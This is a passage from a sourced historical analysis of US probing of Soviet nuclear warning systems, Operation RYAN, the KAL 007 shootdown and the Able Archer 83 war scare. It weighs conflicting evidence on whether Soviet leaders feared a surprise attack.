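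Some admirals suspected that Soviet intelligence was reading the Navy's coded messages, and the Navy used the exercise partly to test this. They were right, since John Walker, a former sailor whom the FBI arrested in 1985, had been giving the KGB cipher material since 1967. But the Soviets had lost track of the fleet anyway, perhaps because ships under radio silence send few messages to read. The Navy could easily have wrongly concluded that its codes were secure, because a rival that does not react may have seen nothing or may be hiding what it knows.

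Forty ships, including three carrier groups, exercised in the north-west Pacific in April and May 1983. They came within 450 miles of Petropavlovsk, a major naval base on the Kamchatka Peninsula. American submarines and aircraft also operated in the protected waters where the Soviet Navy kept many of its nuclear missile submarines.

During this exercise, at least six planes from the carriers *Midway* and *Enterprise* flew a mock bombing run over Zeleny, a fortified Soviet-held island in the Kuril chain. Fischer dates the run to about 4 April in *The 1983 War Scare in US-Soviet Relations*, an article the CIA originally kept secret, while the unclassified study gives 6 April. The Soviet government protested that the planes had flown 20 miles into its airspace and stayed for up to 20 minutes at a time.

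It is unclear whether the overflight was deliberate. A mock bombing run sounds planned, but the journalist Seymour Hersh, whose book is Fischer's source here, wrote that the Navy never publicly acknowledged the overflight or its error, which suggests a mistake. Soviet officials could not have determined the intent from radar, and they suspected a political motive as well as a military one because the United States supported Japan's claim to the island.

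The American chief of naval operations told Congress after the exercise that the Soviets were "naked as a jaybird" on Kamchatka, and knew it. The Navy's own records suggest that the Soviets could see more than his remark implied. *Enterprise VIII (CVAN-65)*, the Naval History and Heritage Command's official history of the carrier, describes heavy Soviet air reconnaissance of the April exercise, although Soviet ships were almost absent. During a smaller exercise the previous September, about 300 miles from Petropavlovsk, Soviet aircraft, ships and submarines had watched the carriers closely.

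The Soviets rehearsed attacks too. In the autumn of 1982, eight Backfire bombers came within striking distance of the US carriers *Enterprise* and *Midway* and simulated cruise missile attacks on them, according to American intelligence sources quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *US says Soviet bombers ran mock attack on fleet* (1982). The carriers' aircraft were practising coordinated strikes in the same waters. Neither side opened fire, and apparently neither mistook the other's rehearsal for a real attack. Both navies had long experience of such encounters, but that experience would not help a missile-warning crew facing something unfamiliar.

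### A thin record, mostly from one side

The evidence is better for the fleet exercises than for the flights. Fischer's description of the flights depends heavily on interviews in *Victory*, a 1994 book by Peter Schweizer. Schweizer argues that a secret offensive by the Reagan administration was the key factor in the Soviet collapse, and former officials who had taken part had reason to remember the flights as effective. Fischer observes that hardly anyone has challenged Schweizer's descriptions, but this is weak support because very few people knew enough to do so.

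The interviews also seem to conflict on whether records were kept. Fred Iklé, a former under secretary of defence, said that nobody had written anything down, to avoid leaving a paper trail. But Schneider remembered seeing classified "after-action reports" on the flights. If Schneider's memory is right, records once existed and might show when and where the aircraft flew and which radars responded. The interviews give no dates or routes for individual flights, so nobody can use them to match a particular flight with a Soviet reaction.

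Fischer could draw on Hersh and on a separate book by the journalist Gregory Vistica for the exercises, and the Navy's history supports some of the details. *Enterprise* met *Midway* on 30 March 1983 and sailed with it into the North Pacific, where the third carrier, *Coral Sea*, joined them on 9 April. These dates are consistent with an overflight on 4 or 6 April by planes from the first two ships, although the Navy's historians do not mention one.

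Mistakes have spread through later accounts. Jones (2013), in *The 1983 War Scare*, an introduction to a large set of declassified documents, places the overflight after the loss of Flight 007, though the overflight came about five months earlier. Jones also says the 1981 fleet sailed through Soviet waters, an error that Fischer had already corrected in Vistica's account. Jones does warn readers about the field, quoting historians who call it "an echo chamber of inadequate research and misguided analysis". Several books that agree about the flights may be repeating the same few interviews.

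### The Soviet watch for a surprise attack

In May 1981, about three months after the first flights, the KGB chief Yuri Andropov told a closed meeting of intelligence officers that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. He announced Operation RYAN, a worldwide intelligence effort to watch for the preparations. Fischer suggests the flights may have helped prompt the operation. American officials reportedly made the same connection when they first learned of RYAN, but this report also comes from Schweizer.

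The timing is suggestive, but it alone can't separate any effect of the flights from the effects of other events at the time. Reagan had become president only weeks before the flights began, and brought a harsher tone and a faster military build-up. Early in 1981 the KGB also used a computer program to forecast world trends, and concluded that the Soviet Union was in effect losing the Cold War.

Andropov feared nuclear war before the flights began, though the flights may have added to his fear. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, recalled that in February 1980 an unusually gloomy Andropov spoke of nuclear war as a real threat. Andropov pointed to statements by President Carter and American officials about the circumstances in which a first strike would be justified. When the KGB made RYAN more urgent in February 1983, its instructions cited the coming deployment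 of American Pershing II missiles in West Germany.

Fischer argues more persuasively that the operations showed Soviet leaders technical weaknesses in their own defences, and that RYAN was partly an attempt to make up for them. The 1981 exercise came too late to have caused Andropov's order in May. But it showed that a large fleet could evade Soviet surveillance, and it ended about two months before KGB stations received their first set of RYAN requirements. Leaders who doubted that their sensors would detect an attack had reason to send spies to look for other signs of one.

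This would differ from discounting, because Soviet leaders would have been doubting the absence of an alarm rather than an alarm itself. A state that discovered a blind spot in its warning model through a rival's probe might likewise look for evidence of an attack elsewhere. How much safer that made the state would depend on the quality of the other evidence.

The fear did not produce a general military alert. In a 1984 estimate, American intelligence agencies found no force-wide preparations for war and inferred that Soviet leaders did not think war was imminent. They did notice that Soviet officials, who had always called Western exercises and reconnaissance flights hostile, now called them preparations for a surprise nuclear attack.

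The analysts could not establish whether American operations had caused the change. Nobody had compared in detail what the two sides were doing at the same time, and the intelligence agencies as a whole did not know about the secret programme, so Fischer considers the analysts' mistake forgivable. The secrecy also made it harder for the American government to learn from the Soviet response and to notice if the probes were doing harm.

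The diplomats may have been no better informed. On 7 April 1983, within days of the overflight of Zeleny, Secretary of State George Shultz and Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, for about 70 minutes and offered new measures to reduce the risk of war through accident or misunderstanding. Shultz's memo to the president, in the Reagan Library's *Diplomatic* files, does not mention the overflight. The Soviet protest may not have arrived yet, or neither side may have wanted to raise it.

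### The overflight and Flight 007

The overflight's effects on Soviet air defence are easier to trace. Fog had grounded the nearest interceptors, and others in the area lacked the fuel to pursue the American planes. Afterwards the air defence forces stayed on alert for the rest of the spring and summer, and some senior officers were transferred, reprimanded or dismissed. According to Fischer's article, Andropov, by then the Soviet leader, gave an order to shoot down any aircraft found in Soviet airspace and threatened to dismiss commanders who refused.

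On 1 September 1983, Korean Air Lines Flight 007, a Boeing 747 flying from New York to Seoul, strayed off course and crossed Kamchatka and Sakhalin. A Soviet fighter shot it down as it was leaving Soviet airspace for the second time, killing all 269 people on board. American intelligence agencies eventually concluded that the Soviets probably did not know it was an airliner. American RC-135 reconnaissance planes regularly flew a similar path, so an officer who saw an unidentified aircraft there had reason to suspect a spy plane first.

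The overflight could plausibly have contributed to the shootdown. Officers who had seen colleagues punished for failing to stop an intruder would worry more about letting the next one escape and less about shooting at the wrong aircraft, so they would need less evidence before firing. James Oberg, a writer on Soviet aerospace who studied the case, believed that the commander at the Sokol air base on Sakhalin was "trigger-happy" after the April intrusion.

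Other evidence suggests that Soviet air defence was already prepared to shoot. To support the account of Andropov's order, Fischer cites two changes in Soviet law that in effect closed the borders to all intruders. One dates from November 1982, more than four months before the overflight. The information about both comes from a pamphlet that Fischer believes was part of a KGB disinformation project. In 1978, before the American programme began, a Soviet fighter fired on another Korean airliner that had strayed over the Kola region, killing two passengers. Peterson's *Maybe You Had to Be There*, an article for National Security Agency staff, covers thirteen cases in which the Soviets shot down American reconnaissance aircraft.

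Confusion may also have played a part. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, heard that eight of the eleven radars on Kamchatka and Sakhalin were out of order, though Oberg doubts this explanation. The overflight probably made the air defence forces more willing to fire, but Soviet commanders could have decided to shoot down Flight 007 without it.

Among themselves, Soviet leaders described the accidental flight as a deliberate probe. In December 1983, the Defence Ministry and the KGB told the Politburo that American intelligence had organised it to collect data on Soviet air defences in the Far East and, if the plane was shot down, to start a worldwide campaign against the Soviet Union.

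The NSA's *KAL-007* (1997), a partly censored article by an agency historian, dismisses the theory that the CIA sent the airliner to provoke a Soviet reaction. Soviet divers recovered the flight recorders within about two months, and the recordings supported the American account. The Soviet government hid them until after the Cold War. Oberg's *KAL 007* (1993) says they spent almost ten years in Soviet military archives before a UN-sponsored inquiry clarified what had happened.

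The Politburo memorandum shows signs of doubt about the spying accusation. It advised against admitting that the Soviet Union had the recorders, because the tapes tended to support the Americans and neither the KGB nor military intelligence had been able to prove that the plane was spying. Some leaders may have believed the accusation anyway, while others found it convenient. Years later the Soviet defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, asked the visiting American defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, why the United States had used the airliner as a spy plane. Fischer thinks that the leaders either believed the accusation or had become captives of their own story.

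If the belief was sincere, earlier probes had made it easier to hold, because American planes had been testing Soviet defences in the same region a few months before. A government with that experience has reason to suspect a probe when a pilot is lost, and that suspicion can be deadly even if nobody thinks a nuclear attack has begun.

### Two decades of "ferret" flights

The 1981 flights had a precedent, which Soviet leaders may have remembered better than American leaders did. Starting in 1950, American aircraft flew "ferret" missions to prepare bomber routes for a possible nuclear war. They located Soviet radars, provoked reactions from them and looked for gaps between them. According to Fischer, the United States flew at least 10,000 reconnaissance missions, and perhaps as many as 20,000, along the Soviet and Chinese borders before satellites took over much of the work. Most stayed outside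 the borders, but some crossed them deliberately.

The missions produced useful intelligence, showing, for example, that the Soviet Union had no early-warning radars along its northern borders until the early 1960s. The United States lost at least 30 aircraft, or roughly one for every 300 to 700 missions. Soviet forces often treated the planes as hostile, but no mission led to war.

This is by far the largest collection of cases, and it suggests that a defender is unlikely to mistake any single probe for the start of a nuclear attack. But its value for missile warning is limited. A surprise attack would need many bombers, so a lone aircraft near the border is poorly suited to one, and the defender could shoot it down. A crew that detects an unexplained missile can only wait, raise the alarm or advise leaders who may be considering a launch of their own.

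In 1970, after North Korea had shot down a Navy EC-121 reconnaissance plane, the United States stopped flying into foreign airspace to provoke reactions. A Defense Department study concluded that the risk of such flights outweighed the gain. This was presumably the risk to the crews, since they had suffered the losses. A decade later, the officials behind the new programme came close to reviving the practice by having planes fly towards the border and turn away before reaching it.

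### The alert that was meant to be noticed

In October 1969 the United States ran a secret nuclear alert. President Richard Nixon wanted the Soviet Union to press North Vietnam for concessions, and hoped to bring this about by appearing ready to do something reckless. Scott Sagan and Jeremi Suri reconstructed the episode in *The Madman Nuclear Alert* (2003), and William Burr and Jeffrey Kimball in *Nixon's Nuclear Specter* (2015).

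For more than two weeks, American forces around the world took steps that Soviet intelligence would probably detect but that would not look like an attack. Strategic Air Command stopped training flights and put more bombers on ground alert. Towards the end, nuclear-armed B-52s flew patrols in the far north. The public did not know about these steps, and commanders were not told why they had to raise readiness.

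The alert was meant to signal resolve, not to probe, so it depended on Soviet leaders noticing it and connecting it with Vietnam. There is little evidence that they did. Dobrynin met Nixon on 20 October, during the alert, and they discussed Vietnam and arms control, but the known records do not show Dobrynin raising the alert. Soviet policy on Vietnam did not visibly change. Within weeks the two governments opened talks on limiting strategic weapons, which suggests that any alarm in Moscow was not severe.

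Soviet leaders could also reasonably have connected the unusual American activity with China. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border that year, and in mid-October China put its own forces on high alert for fear of a Soviet attack. The Americans had designed the signal around a different dispute, which may not have been the Soviets' main concern at the time.

The 1969 case is useful mainly as a comparison with probing. American documents explain Nixon's purpose in some detail, while the flights of 1981 left few public records, but in neither case did the Soviets understand what the Americans intended. They apparently missed the threat Nixon meant to convey in 1969, and in 1983 they accused the Americans of planning a nuclear attack that no American leader intended. A state that plans a probe cannot safely assume that its rival will interpret it as intended.

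Without Soviet records, historians cannot tell whether the Soviets discounted the alert of 1969, failed to notice it, chose to ignore it as an obvious bluff, or believed it concerned China.

### Strikes on Russian warning radars

The most direct interference with nuclear warning equipment in recent years has come from wartime attacks. In May 2024, Ukrainian drones struck a Russian early-warning radar near Armavir, in southern Russia, and satellite photographs showed damage to the building. A few days later, drones attacked another warning radar near Orsk, well over a thousand kilometres from Ukrainian-held territory. Both are Voronezh radars, a modern type that Russia uses to detect ballistic missiles.

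The strikes alarmed some American officials, who regarded the radars as part of the nuclear balance. One told The Washington Post that the radars had not supported Russia's war against Ukraine, and that Russia might conclude somebody was targeting its ability to deter the United States. A Ukrainian official disagreed and presented the radars as a conventional military target, saying that Russia used them to track Ukrainian missiles and drones.

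Russia's published nuclear policy gave the Americans grounds for concern. Since 2020 it had listed an attack on critical state or military sites among the conditions for possible nuclear use, if the attack would disrupt the response of Russia's nuclear forces. Warning radars fit that description well. Russia also had only a few warning satellites, which made each radar more important.

Russia did not use nuclear weapons in response, and it showed no public sign of mistaking the radar strikes for the start of an American attack. In November 2024 it published a revised nuclear policy, which kept the condition about critical sites and treated aggression by a non-nuclear state backed by a nuclear state as a joint attack. But the revision followed months of argument over whether Ukraine could fire Western missiles deep into Russia, so the radar strikes were at most one reason among several. In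 June 2025 Ukraine went further and sent drones against long-range bombers at several Russian air bases, and Russia again did not respond with nuclear weapons.

Circumstances made it easier for Russia to stay calm after losing part of its warning system, so these cases may not show how a nuclear power would react in other situations. Russia was already at war with Ukraine, which had no nuclear weapons and frequently attacked Russian military sites. A strike on a radar was therefore to be expected whether or not the United States was planning an attack, and it should hardly have changed Russia's estimate of the odds of an American nuclear strike. The same damage during a confrontation between Russia and the United States, with no Ukrainian war to explain it, would be much stronger evidence of a coming American attack.

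The strikes were not probes either, since their apparent purpose was to damage radars, and both sides could see the damage. A peacetime probe of a warning model would ideally leave the equipment intact, and the owner might see no obvious culprit or motive. Russia's restraint shows how one government responded to a loss it could explain, but it is much weaker evidence of how a government would respond to an event it could not explain.

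### Close approaches to satellites

Warning satellites may be easier to approach without open hostilities, because manoeuvring near another satellite is not in itself an attack. Many of the satellites that watch for missile launches fly in geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 kilometres above the equator. In 2008 and 2009, the United States showed that it could inspect an object there by using two small experimental satellites to examine one of its own missile-warning satellites, which had failed. Since 2014 it has also operated a group of satellites whose announced purpose is to observe other objects in that region.

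The best-known approaches to other countries' satellites have involved targets other than warning satellites. In 2017 a Russian satellite, Luch-Olymp, came close to Athena-Fidus, a French-Italian military communications satellite. Florence Parly, France's defence minister, made this public the following year and called it espionage. In early 2020, General John Raymond, the head of the US Space Force, said that two Russian satellites were following an American government satellite, and called their behaviour unusual and disturbing. Independent trackers had identified the American satellite as a reconnaissance satellite in a much lower orbit than Athena-Fidus.

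In both cases the owner monitored the approach and complained publicly, but did not treat it as the start of a war. France also announced plans for satellites that could protect its own. These responses don't show how a government would react if the target were a warning satellite. There is much less public evidence of rivals closely approaching those satellites. Militaries have reason to keep such encounters secret, since by complaining publicly they would reveal how well they can track the rival's satellites.

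In peacetime, an approach in geosynchronous orbit may take days or longer, so the satellite's owner has time to compare tracks, ask questions through diplomats and move the satellite. In a crisis, officials might be less willing to wait. A satellite close enough to take photographs may also be close enough to interfere with the owner's sensor, and if the sensor then failed, the owner would have to decide whether this was a fault or the first step of an attack. During the Cold War, NORAD's practice was to treat the unexplained loss of a sensor in a crisis as a sign of attack, and an owner today might dangerously conclude the same.

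### What is missing from the targets' side

There is no public evidence that a government in any of these cases mistook a particular probe for a nuclear attack already under way. The documented errors were slower and less direct. Soviet officials came to describe Western exercises and flights as preparations for a surprise attack, and an air defence force destroyed an airliner after months on alert. These errors are consistent with the view that probing can make a rival more suspicious over time, but they do not show whether a missile-warning crew with minutes to decide would have reported a probe as an attack.

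The most useful records would be those of the radar crews, which for the 1981 flights means the logs of Soviet radar stations and the reports that officers sent to Moscow. They might show whether crews grew more nervous with each approach or came to regard the flights as routine, which would be the closest available evidence on discounting. Fischer had to rely instead on the memories of American officials, Soviet defectors and retired diplomats.

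More records survive about Flight 007, because it became an international scandal and the Politburo had to decide what to tell the world. The Wilson Center's *CPSU CC Politburo Meeting* (1983) translates draft minutes from 8 September, when the leaders discussed holding a press conference about the plane. The Wilson Center's *The South Korean Passenger Aircraft Incident (1983)* (1992) translates the Russian foreign ministry's files on the affair, which a ministry official reviewed in 1992. The files show that the government told its embassies the flight was an intelligence operation, and cited its route over military bases as a reason.

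The review does not mention the overflight of April 1983. This is only weak evidence against a connection, because the files deal mostly with protests, sanctions and meetings at the United Nations, while an order from Andropov to shoot down intruders would have gone through military channels. If a copy survives in a Russian archive, it could show when he gave the order and whether the overflight was the reason.

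American secrecy adds to the problem. Censors removed passages from Fischer's article before its release, including some relevant to the origin of the story about Andropov's order. According to Jones, when researchers asked the National Security Agency in 2008 for its records on the war scare, it replied that it had 81 relevant documents and would release none of them. Any Soviet communications the agency intercepted could show which American flights Soviet air defence noticed and what its officers thought they were.

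## Able Archer 83: a nuclear exercise and the Soviet alert

In November 1983, NATO staff officers rehearsed a nuclear war against the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, and parts of the Soviet armed forces went on alert. The exercise, Able Archer 83, followed more than two years of American flights and naval exercises near Soviet borders, but it had a different purpose. NATO held it every year to train its own staff. Historians now have evidence from both sides, and they still disagree about whether anyone in Moscow believed the exercise was cover for a real attack.

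### What NATO rehearsed

Able Archer was a command-post exercise, in which headquarters exchange messages and practise procedures while few troops move. It came at the end of Autumn Forge, a series of much larger exercises across Western Europe. In the 1983 series, 170 flights under radio silence brought 19,000 American soldiers to Europe, according to Jones, Blanton and Harper in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (2015).

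Miles describes the exercise's script in *The War Scare That Wasn’t* (2020). In the script, proxy wars in Iran, Syria and Yemen draw in the superpowers, and Soviet troops invade Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway. On 4 November they cross into West Germany, using chemical weapons. NATO responds with its own chemical weapons and then with nuclear strikes on cities in Eastern Europe. When these fail to stop the advance, it launches an all-out attack.

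Soviet intelligence had followed earlier Able Archers, but the 1983 exercise was different. A British report of March 1984, quoted by the National Security Archive (2025), describes substantial changes to the procedures and message formats for moving from conventional to nuclear war. In earlier years, NATO forces notionally started at General Alert. In 1983, messages sent before the exercise notionally moved them from normal readiness through the alert phases to General Alert. A Soviet listener could therefore follow the imaginary mobilisation from beginning to end, much as they might follow a real one.

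Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads. Staff practised moving from their permanent war headquarters to an alternate one, and sometimes mistakenly called B-52 flights nuclear "strikes". However, the National Security Council kept President Reagan, Vice President Bush and the Joint Chiefs of Staff out of the exercise to make it clearer that this was only a rehearsal.

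The sources give different start dates for Able Archer. The British report gives 2 November, an American general who was in Germany at the time remembered 3 November, and Miles says the script ran from 7 November. Both the British report and Miles give 11 November as the end date. The start date affects how one interprets the Soviet alert, which began on the evening of 2 November.

### Operation RYAN and its indicators

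Soviet officers had a particular reason to be wary of NATO exercises, because the Soviet Union had itself used Warsaw Pact exercises as cover for moving troops into Czechoslovakia in 1968. In February 1983, the KGB warned its stations abroad that a nuclear attack might come "under the guise of maneuvers", according to a collection of Soviet documents from the National Security Archive (2018).

The warning was part of Operation RYAN, which Andropov had announced in 1981 to watch for a surprise attack. The KGB gave its stations seven immediate tasks and thirteen longer-term ones. Officers had to find out where Western leaders would go in a war, check blood bank stocks and watch church leaders. They also had to report at least every two weeks on the government bodies that would be involved in a nuclear war. According to Miles, other possible signs of a coming attack included unusually full car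 parks, guests abruptly leaving official dinners, museums closing to evacuate their collections, and the mass slaughter of livestock.

Most of these signs can have innocent causes. In late October 1983, American bases tightened security after a bomb killed US marines in Beirut, and secret messages between Washington and London increased because the United States had invaded Grenada, a former British colony. A KGB officer with a checklist could have counted both as preparations for war. Nobody had a real nuclear attack to learn from when deciding which signs mattered, and the same is true for warning models today.

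RYAN also included a computer program, which makes it a distant forerunner of a warning model. The KGB wanted the program to combine intelligence from many fields quickly enough to detect an attack. According to Jones and colleagues, it weighed 40,000 military, political and economic factors, and calculated that by 1984 Soviet power had fallen to 45% of American power. This estimate of the balance of power could make leaders more anxious, but it could not show whether an attack was about to begin.

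The RYAN system was far from finished when Able Archer took place. About a month earlier, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told East German colleagues that "the central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken". The project belonged to a KGB research institute, and its staff did not settle on a final list of 292 indicators until 1986. Markus Wolf, the East German spymaster, called RYAN a "burdensome waste of time". Miles concludes that no Soviet leader would have launched a nuclear strike because of RYAN.

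That conclusion is convincing for the computer but less so for the reports from officers abroad, which had already begun. Kryuchkov said in the same conversation that a few KGB officers had orders to report every two weeks. Oleg Gordievsky, the KGB officer in London who spied for Britain, recalled that stations had to pass on alarming information even if they doubted it, which biased the reports toward alarm.

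By Bayes' rule, such a report should hardly change anyone's estimate of the odds of an attack, because a station that must pass on every alarming rumour will send many in peacetime. Leaders who overlooked this would become more worried with each report and might then ask for more. An official American review later called this process a "self-reinforcing cycle".

It is unclear how much Andropov himself expected an attack. In July 1981 he told Erich Mielke, East Germany's security minister, that the United States was preparing for war but did not want to start one. He thought the Americans wanted enough military superiority to get their way without fighting, though he added that he might be wrong.

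### The alert and Perroots's decision

The fullest account of the Soviet alert is a January 1989 memorandum by Leonard Perroots, who in 1983 was the intelligence chief of US Air Forces in Europe, based at Ramstein in West Germany. The State Department published the text in *Editorial Note*, an appendix to its official history of relations with the Soviet Union.

According to American signals intelligence, the fighter-bomber divisions of the Soviet air force in East Germany raised their readiness at 19:00 GMT on 2 November. Staff had to man command posts around the clock, and each regiment had to arm one squadron and keep it on 30-minute alert to "destroy first-line enemy targets". If every regiment did so, at least 108 aircraft were on alert.

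A squadron at Neuruppin asked to fly without its defensive radar-jamming pods because of an unexpected weight and balance problem. Perroots's analysts inferred that the squadron was loading a combination of weapons it had never carried before.

Perroots saw the first report on the morning of 5 November, more than two days after the alert began, and told his commander, General Billy Minter, that it was probably a reaction to Able Archer. Minter asked whether to raise the readiness of American forces. Perroots advised against it because there was too little evidence to justify it, and said they would watch the situation carefully. At the time, Ramstein and other bases were pretending to prepare aircraft for combat as part of the exercise.

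A second report arrived on 2 December, three weeks after the exercise. It said that the Soviet 4th Air Army, based in Poland, had also gone on alert, on the orders of the head of the Soviet Air Forces, Marshal Kutakhov. The alert included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Perroots later wrote that the two reports together gave a much more ominous picture, and that he was uncertain what advice he would have given if he had had both in time.

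The American warning indicators, a checklist of activities that might precede a Soviet attack, apparently failed too. Soviet air units facing central Europe had secretly stopped flying, but analysts could find a harmless explanation for each day without flights. The order to stop came on a Wednesday evening, so the first two days led into a weekend, and the next Monday was the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution. Analysts raised just one warning indicator, and only about 9 November, when the aircraft had been on the ground for a week and photographs showed fully armed fighters on alert at an East German base.

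In its reply to Perroots, which the appendix also includes, the CIA wrote that the Pentagon's indicators did show Soviet air units at a high state of alert, and that Perroots recommended no response despite this evidence. Perroots may have meant that the indicators missed the order itself, and the CIA may have had the later photographs in mind. In both accounts, a commander had to decide how to respond before anyone had put the evidence together.

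The timing suggests that the Soviet alert was a planned precaution. British dating puts its start on the evening of the exercise's first day, Perroots puts it on the evening before, and Miles puts it five days before the exercise began. Soviet commanders therefore probably didn't order the alert in a panic over something they heard during the nuclear part of the exercise. They may have heard the messages sent before the exercise, but they also knew roughly when the exercise would take place.

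### The 1990 review and the Soviet military's own warnings

American intelligence agencies at first saw little to worry about. According to a CIA analysis of December 1983, published by the National Security Archive, Moscow was "playing up the 'war danger'" and did not expect a confrontation soon. The agencies reached the same conclusion in two estimates in 1984. In one, they argued that Soviet leaders would not have limited the alert to selected air units if they had really feared an attack.

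Perroots, by then head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, disagreed strongly enough to send the memorandum around Washington just before retiring. One recipient was the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviewed hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. Its report, *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), remained secret until October 2015.

The board concluded that the United States might accidentally have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". As Jones and colleagues summarise the report, the Warsaw Pact made more than 36 intelligence flights, significantly more than during earlier exercises. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage sites to the units that would use them. The Pact stopped all flights except intelligence missions from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible available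 for combat. The board had "little doubt" that the exercise genuinely worried the Soviets, but admitted that the depth of their concern was hard to judge.

The board also criticised the reasoning behind the 1984 estimates. Analysts had taken the limited scale of the alert as evidence that Moscow was calm, but had not said what they would expect to see if Moscow were afraid. Without that comparison, the scale of the alert is weak evidence either way. A frightened government might also keep its preparations small and secret to avoid provoking the attack it feared. The analysts had found a separate motive for each odd Soviet action without seriously considering whether fear might explain several of them.

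The board had hindsight and long interviews with Gordievsky, who defected in 1985, but no access to Soviet or East German archives. Its evidence is therefore strong on what Soviet forces did but much weaker on what Soviet leaders thought.

Soviet military statements fill part of that gap. On 19 November 1983, the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, wrote in *Pravda* that NATO exercises were "increasingly difficult to distinguish from a real deployment of armed forces for aggression". In February 1984, Colonel L. V. Levadov repeated the warning in *Military Thought*, a confidential journal of the Soviet General Staff. He covered NATO's exercises of the previous year, including Able Archer, and wrote that it had been "difficult to catch the difference" between training and actual preparation for large-scale aggression.

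Levadov attributed this judgement to "Western military observers". The National Security Archive suggests that he used the phrase as cover, so that he could admit a weakness in Soviet warning without seeming to criticise the armed forces. He may instead have been borrowing a Western complaint to make NATO look reckless. Both he and Ustinov were writing about exercises in general, and their words fit the large troop movements of Autumn Forge better than they fit Able Archer. The article is good evidence that Soviet officers considered confusing exercises with attacks a serious problem, but weaker evidence that anyone confused them in November 1983.

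In *Military exercises and the dangers of misunderstandings* (2016), Heuser found similar fears in the records of secret Warsaw Pact meetings. In January 1983 Marshal Viktor Kulikov, the alliance's commander-in-chief, told defence ministers that NATO would be able to attack almost without major preparations, under cover of its large annual exercises. Kulikov had a reason to exaggerate, because he wanted new weapons to match NATO's, but he was speaking in secret, which makes it hard to dismiss all such talk as propaganda for Western audiences.

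### The case against a war scare

Miles argues that the popular story that the exercise brought the world to the brink of nuclear war depends almost entirely on Gordievsky. He remembered an urgent telegram from Moscow on 8 or 9 November suggesting that the countdown to an American first strike might have begun. Nobody has found this telegram in an archive, and KGB officers who were at the Washington embassy did not recall seeing it. The documents Gordievsky smuggled out of the Soviet Union confirm that RYAN existed, but none links it directly to Able Archer.

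Records from the Soviet Union's allies show little alarm. In September 1983 the East German defence minister told the country's leader, Erich Honecker, that the exercise would go much as in earlier years. According to an East German military overview, the move to nuclear war served the purposes of the exercise and did not reflect NATO's view of the world situation. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters in Brussels, reported no sign that the alliance was preparing for war. A Czechoslovak intelligence report on Autumn Forge contains barely more than a page on Able Archer.

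Some of these documents record what officials expected before the exercise, so they aren't evidence of how anyone reacted during it. East German military intelligence did report during the exercise, and Heuser found no sign in those reports that observers had noticed anything worrying. Heuser thinks leading Soviet commanders feared an attack under cover of an exercise, so the East German observers closest to this one seem to have been calmer than some of the marshals.

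Soviet listeners may also have had a direct way to tell a rehearsal from a real order. General Gelii Batenin, who had served on the Soviet General Staff, discussed this in an interview for *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (1995), a study for the Pentagon by Hines, Mishulovich and Shull. According to the interview, as quoted by Miles, Soviet officers "listened to the hourly circuit verification signal" on NATO's channels for releasing nuclear weapons and believed they would recognise a release order. Kryuchkov of the KGB supported this account.

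If they were right, they could wait for a real order instead of guessing from NATO's other preparations. But no real order ever tested the belief Batenin described, and NATO had just changed its message formats. The channel also would not reveal an attack ordered through a different one. Even so, officers who trusted it had less reason to fear the exercise or to strike first.

Miles finds almost no sign of alarm among the top Soviet leaders. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, had held an emergency meeting the day after the Soviets shot down Flight 007, but when it met on 15 November, it discussed only domestic matters. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a member, said that the exercise never came to the Politburo's attention. Several generals and officials denied that anyone had seriously expected an attack. When a satellite falsely indicated American missiles in September, the General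 Staff quickly accepted the duty officer's judgement that the alarm was false, which would also be surprising if the leadership had been expecting war.

The National Security Archive replies that Andropov governed from a hospital bed, so there may be no minutes of the important conversations. Miles answers that Andropov's bodyguards remembered no emergency visits, and that several people who would have been called to his bedside later denied there had been a scare.

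Some of the denials are weaker than they appear. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, then second in command of the General Staff, told an interviewer that he did not remember Able Archer 83, but he named Autumn Forge, the series which included it, as one of the most dangerous NATO exercises. Soviet officers often did not use the name Able Archer, so a question about it could produce a misleading answer. Batenin felt no fear of imminent war, but he could not recall a more tense period since the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

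The dispute over the alert concerns its size and timing. Miles accepts that some air units and intercontinental missile bases raised their readiness, but notes that the missile bases stayed well below the level for war. Officers there heard that the reason was the national holiday on 7 November. Miles also dates the end of the alert to 9 November, the day the exercise script turned to nuclear war, and argues that frightened leaders would be unlikely to relax just as the most dangerous part of the exercise began.

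This argument would be strong if the dates were certain. According to the 1990 report, most flights were suspended until 10 November, and Miles elsewhere places the part of the exercise involving nuclear use between 7 and 11 November. Colonel General Viktor Yesin, one of the sources Miles cites for the end of the alert, told interviewers that Soviet missile forces were on heightened combat alert during the exercise's climax. Yesin worked at the headquarters of those forces and recalled receiving updates every six to eight hours. He said Soviet officers knew it was an exercise but "couldn't fully eliminate the chance" of a real strike.

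Yesin's account also weakens the American estimate of 1984, in which analysts inferred that Moscow was calm from the fact that only selected air units had raised their readiness. If missile units did so too, the analysts' evidence was incomplete, and the alert, though still limited, was broader than they believed.

Miles responded to Perroots's memorandum soon after its publication. In *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (2021), he pointed out that the story of the jamming pods does not prove that any aircraft carried nuclear weapons. The objection is fair, since Perroots's analysts were guessing from a weight-and-balance problem.

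Miles also argued that Perroots changed his mind years later because of Gordievsky's stories rather than new information about Soviet forces. The memorandum does not support this. Perroots received the report on the 4th Air Army in December 1983 and spent the next six months raising the alarm with other officers. Gordievsky knew nothing about the military alert, so the evidence for it does not depend on him, however the telegram is interpreted.

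### Risks below the leadership

Soviet air units went on an unusual alert that apparently included nuclear preparations, but there is no good evidence that Soviet leaders believed an attack was coming or considered striking first. This does not mean the episode was safe, since much of the danger may have lain further down the chain of command, where officers had less information than the General Staff and more direct control over weapons.

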